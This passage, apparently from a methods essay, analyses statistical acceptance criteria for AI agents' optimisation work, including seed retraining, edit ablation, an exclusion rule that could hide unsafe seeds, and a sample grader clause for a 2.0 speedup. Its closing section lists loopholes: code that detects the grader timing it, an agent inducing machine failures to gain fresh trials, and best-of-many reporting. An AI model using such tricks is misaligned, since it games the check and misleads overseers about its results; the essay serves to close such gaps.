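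Both results easily cleared the required margin of two baseline standard deviations:

| Task | Baseline, ten seeds | Chosen configuration, ten new seeds | Improvement in baseline standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting point, final distance in meters | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 15.0 |
| Docking, combined score (lower is better) | 8.45 ± 1.55 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 5.2 |

Retraining also changed which configuration won. The best single docking run had scored 0.33, but on ten new seeds the same configuration averaged 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A larger network averaged 0.38 and was much steadier, so the system chose it. Because the system uses the same new runs to pick the winner and to report its average, that average may still be slightly too good, but with only a few candidates the effect is small.

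The limit of two standard deviations is stricter than it sounds, because it uses the standard deviation of single runs. With ten runs on each side and equal noise, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations, so a useless change would pass only if chance produced a difference of about 4.5 standard errors. However, small improvements never pass reliably, no matter how many runs support them. On the timed speedrun, two standard deviations correspond to about 22 training steps, which is more than many real advances.

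The system then tests which of the agent's edits matter by undoing them one at a time. If undoing an edit makes the result worse by at least one standard deviation on a single seed, the system keeps the edit. Otherwise it tries a second seed and marks the edit for removal if the average change is less than half a standard deviation. In the meeting-point task, five edits mattered and four seemed to do nothing. But removing all four together raised the final distance from 0.101 to 0.192 meters, so the system kept them.

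The increase of 0.091 meters is only about a third of the baseline's standard deviation, but 13 times the tuned controller's. The baseline's standard deviation is a sensible unit for deciding whether the whole improvement is real, but the tuned controller's would be better for judging individual edits.

#### Whether the exclusion rule is a loophole

The credibility layer drops any retrained controller whose best training loss is more than twice the original run's, to exclude runs that other jobs on the machine slowed down. This rule can also hide seeds on which the recipe works badly.

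The exclusion also affects the safety check, which requires every remaining controller to stay out of the forbidden zone. Suppose training fails on one seed in five, and every failure both doubles the training loss and produces an unsafe controller. All ten controllers would be safe only 11% of the time, but with the failures excluded, the remaining controllers would always pass. Exclusion is more likely because the system picked the original run for its good result, and that run's training loss may have been unusually low.

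There is no sign that this happened. Jain and Linares report ten controllers for each task, and all ten docking controllers were safe. But they don't say how many runs were excluded, so a reader can't tell whether the system launched exactly ten runs or replaced some. A better rule would detect slowdowns directly from the number of training rounds completed or the time each one took. When a run looks suspicious, the system could repeat the same seed on an idle machine and count the new result, whatever it is. For a safety limit, an unexplained run should count as a failure.

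### A complete criterion for the 2.0 target

The following clause combines these repairs for the running example:

> The new program must have an average speedup of at least 2.0 on the stated type of machine and kind of input. You may measure as often as you like while you work, but those measurements do not count toward acceptance. When you are ready, you submit one version. The grader will store it, choose a machine, and only then draw new inputs. It will run the old and new programs once each without timing them, then time 20 pairs, alternating which program goes first, and divide the old time by the new time in each pair. Your version passes if the mean of the 20 ratios, minus 2.29 times their standard deviation divided by √20, is at least 2.0. All 20 pairs count. If the new program crashes, times out or gives a wrong answer, the attempt fails. If the machine itself fails, the grader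 will discard the whole set and start again without looking at the ratios. You have three attempts in total, over all versions, sessions and copies of yourself, and you must report the mean and standard deviation of every attempt, including failed ones.

The multiplier of 2.29 gives each attempt a false-pass rate of 1.67%, a third of the total budget of 5%. With a standard deviation of 0.06 for each ratio, the chances of passing are approximately:

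| True speedup | Passes on the first attempt | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1.99 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 2.00 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 2.02 | 23% | 55% |
| 2.05 | 91% | over 99.9% |

Code with a true speedup of 1.95 passed 90% of the time when the agent could report the best of ten runs, but now it almost never passes. Code with a speedup of 2.02 should pass but fails all three attempts 45% of the time, so the agent should aim for about 2.05. Each attempt takes 40 timed runs across the old and new code. If the old code takes 10 seconds to run and the new code about five, one attempt takes five minutes and all three take 15. If the old code took an hour, a single attempt would take about 30 hours, and a confidence sequence that can stop early would be worth the extra complexity.

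Some loopholes remain. The formula can't detect an error that all 20 pairs share, such as a machine whose cooling favors the new program, and only a second machine would reveal it. The program could also detect that the grader is timing it and behave differently, which is a form of tampering that has to be caught by inspecting the code. Someone has to decide what counts as a machine failure, and an agent that can cause such failures could use them to get a fresh set of pairs. The limit of three attempts also depends on the person, who may assign the task again after the third failure and give the agent a new set of attempts.
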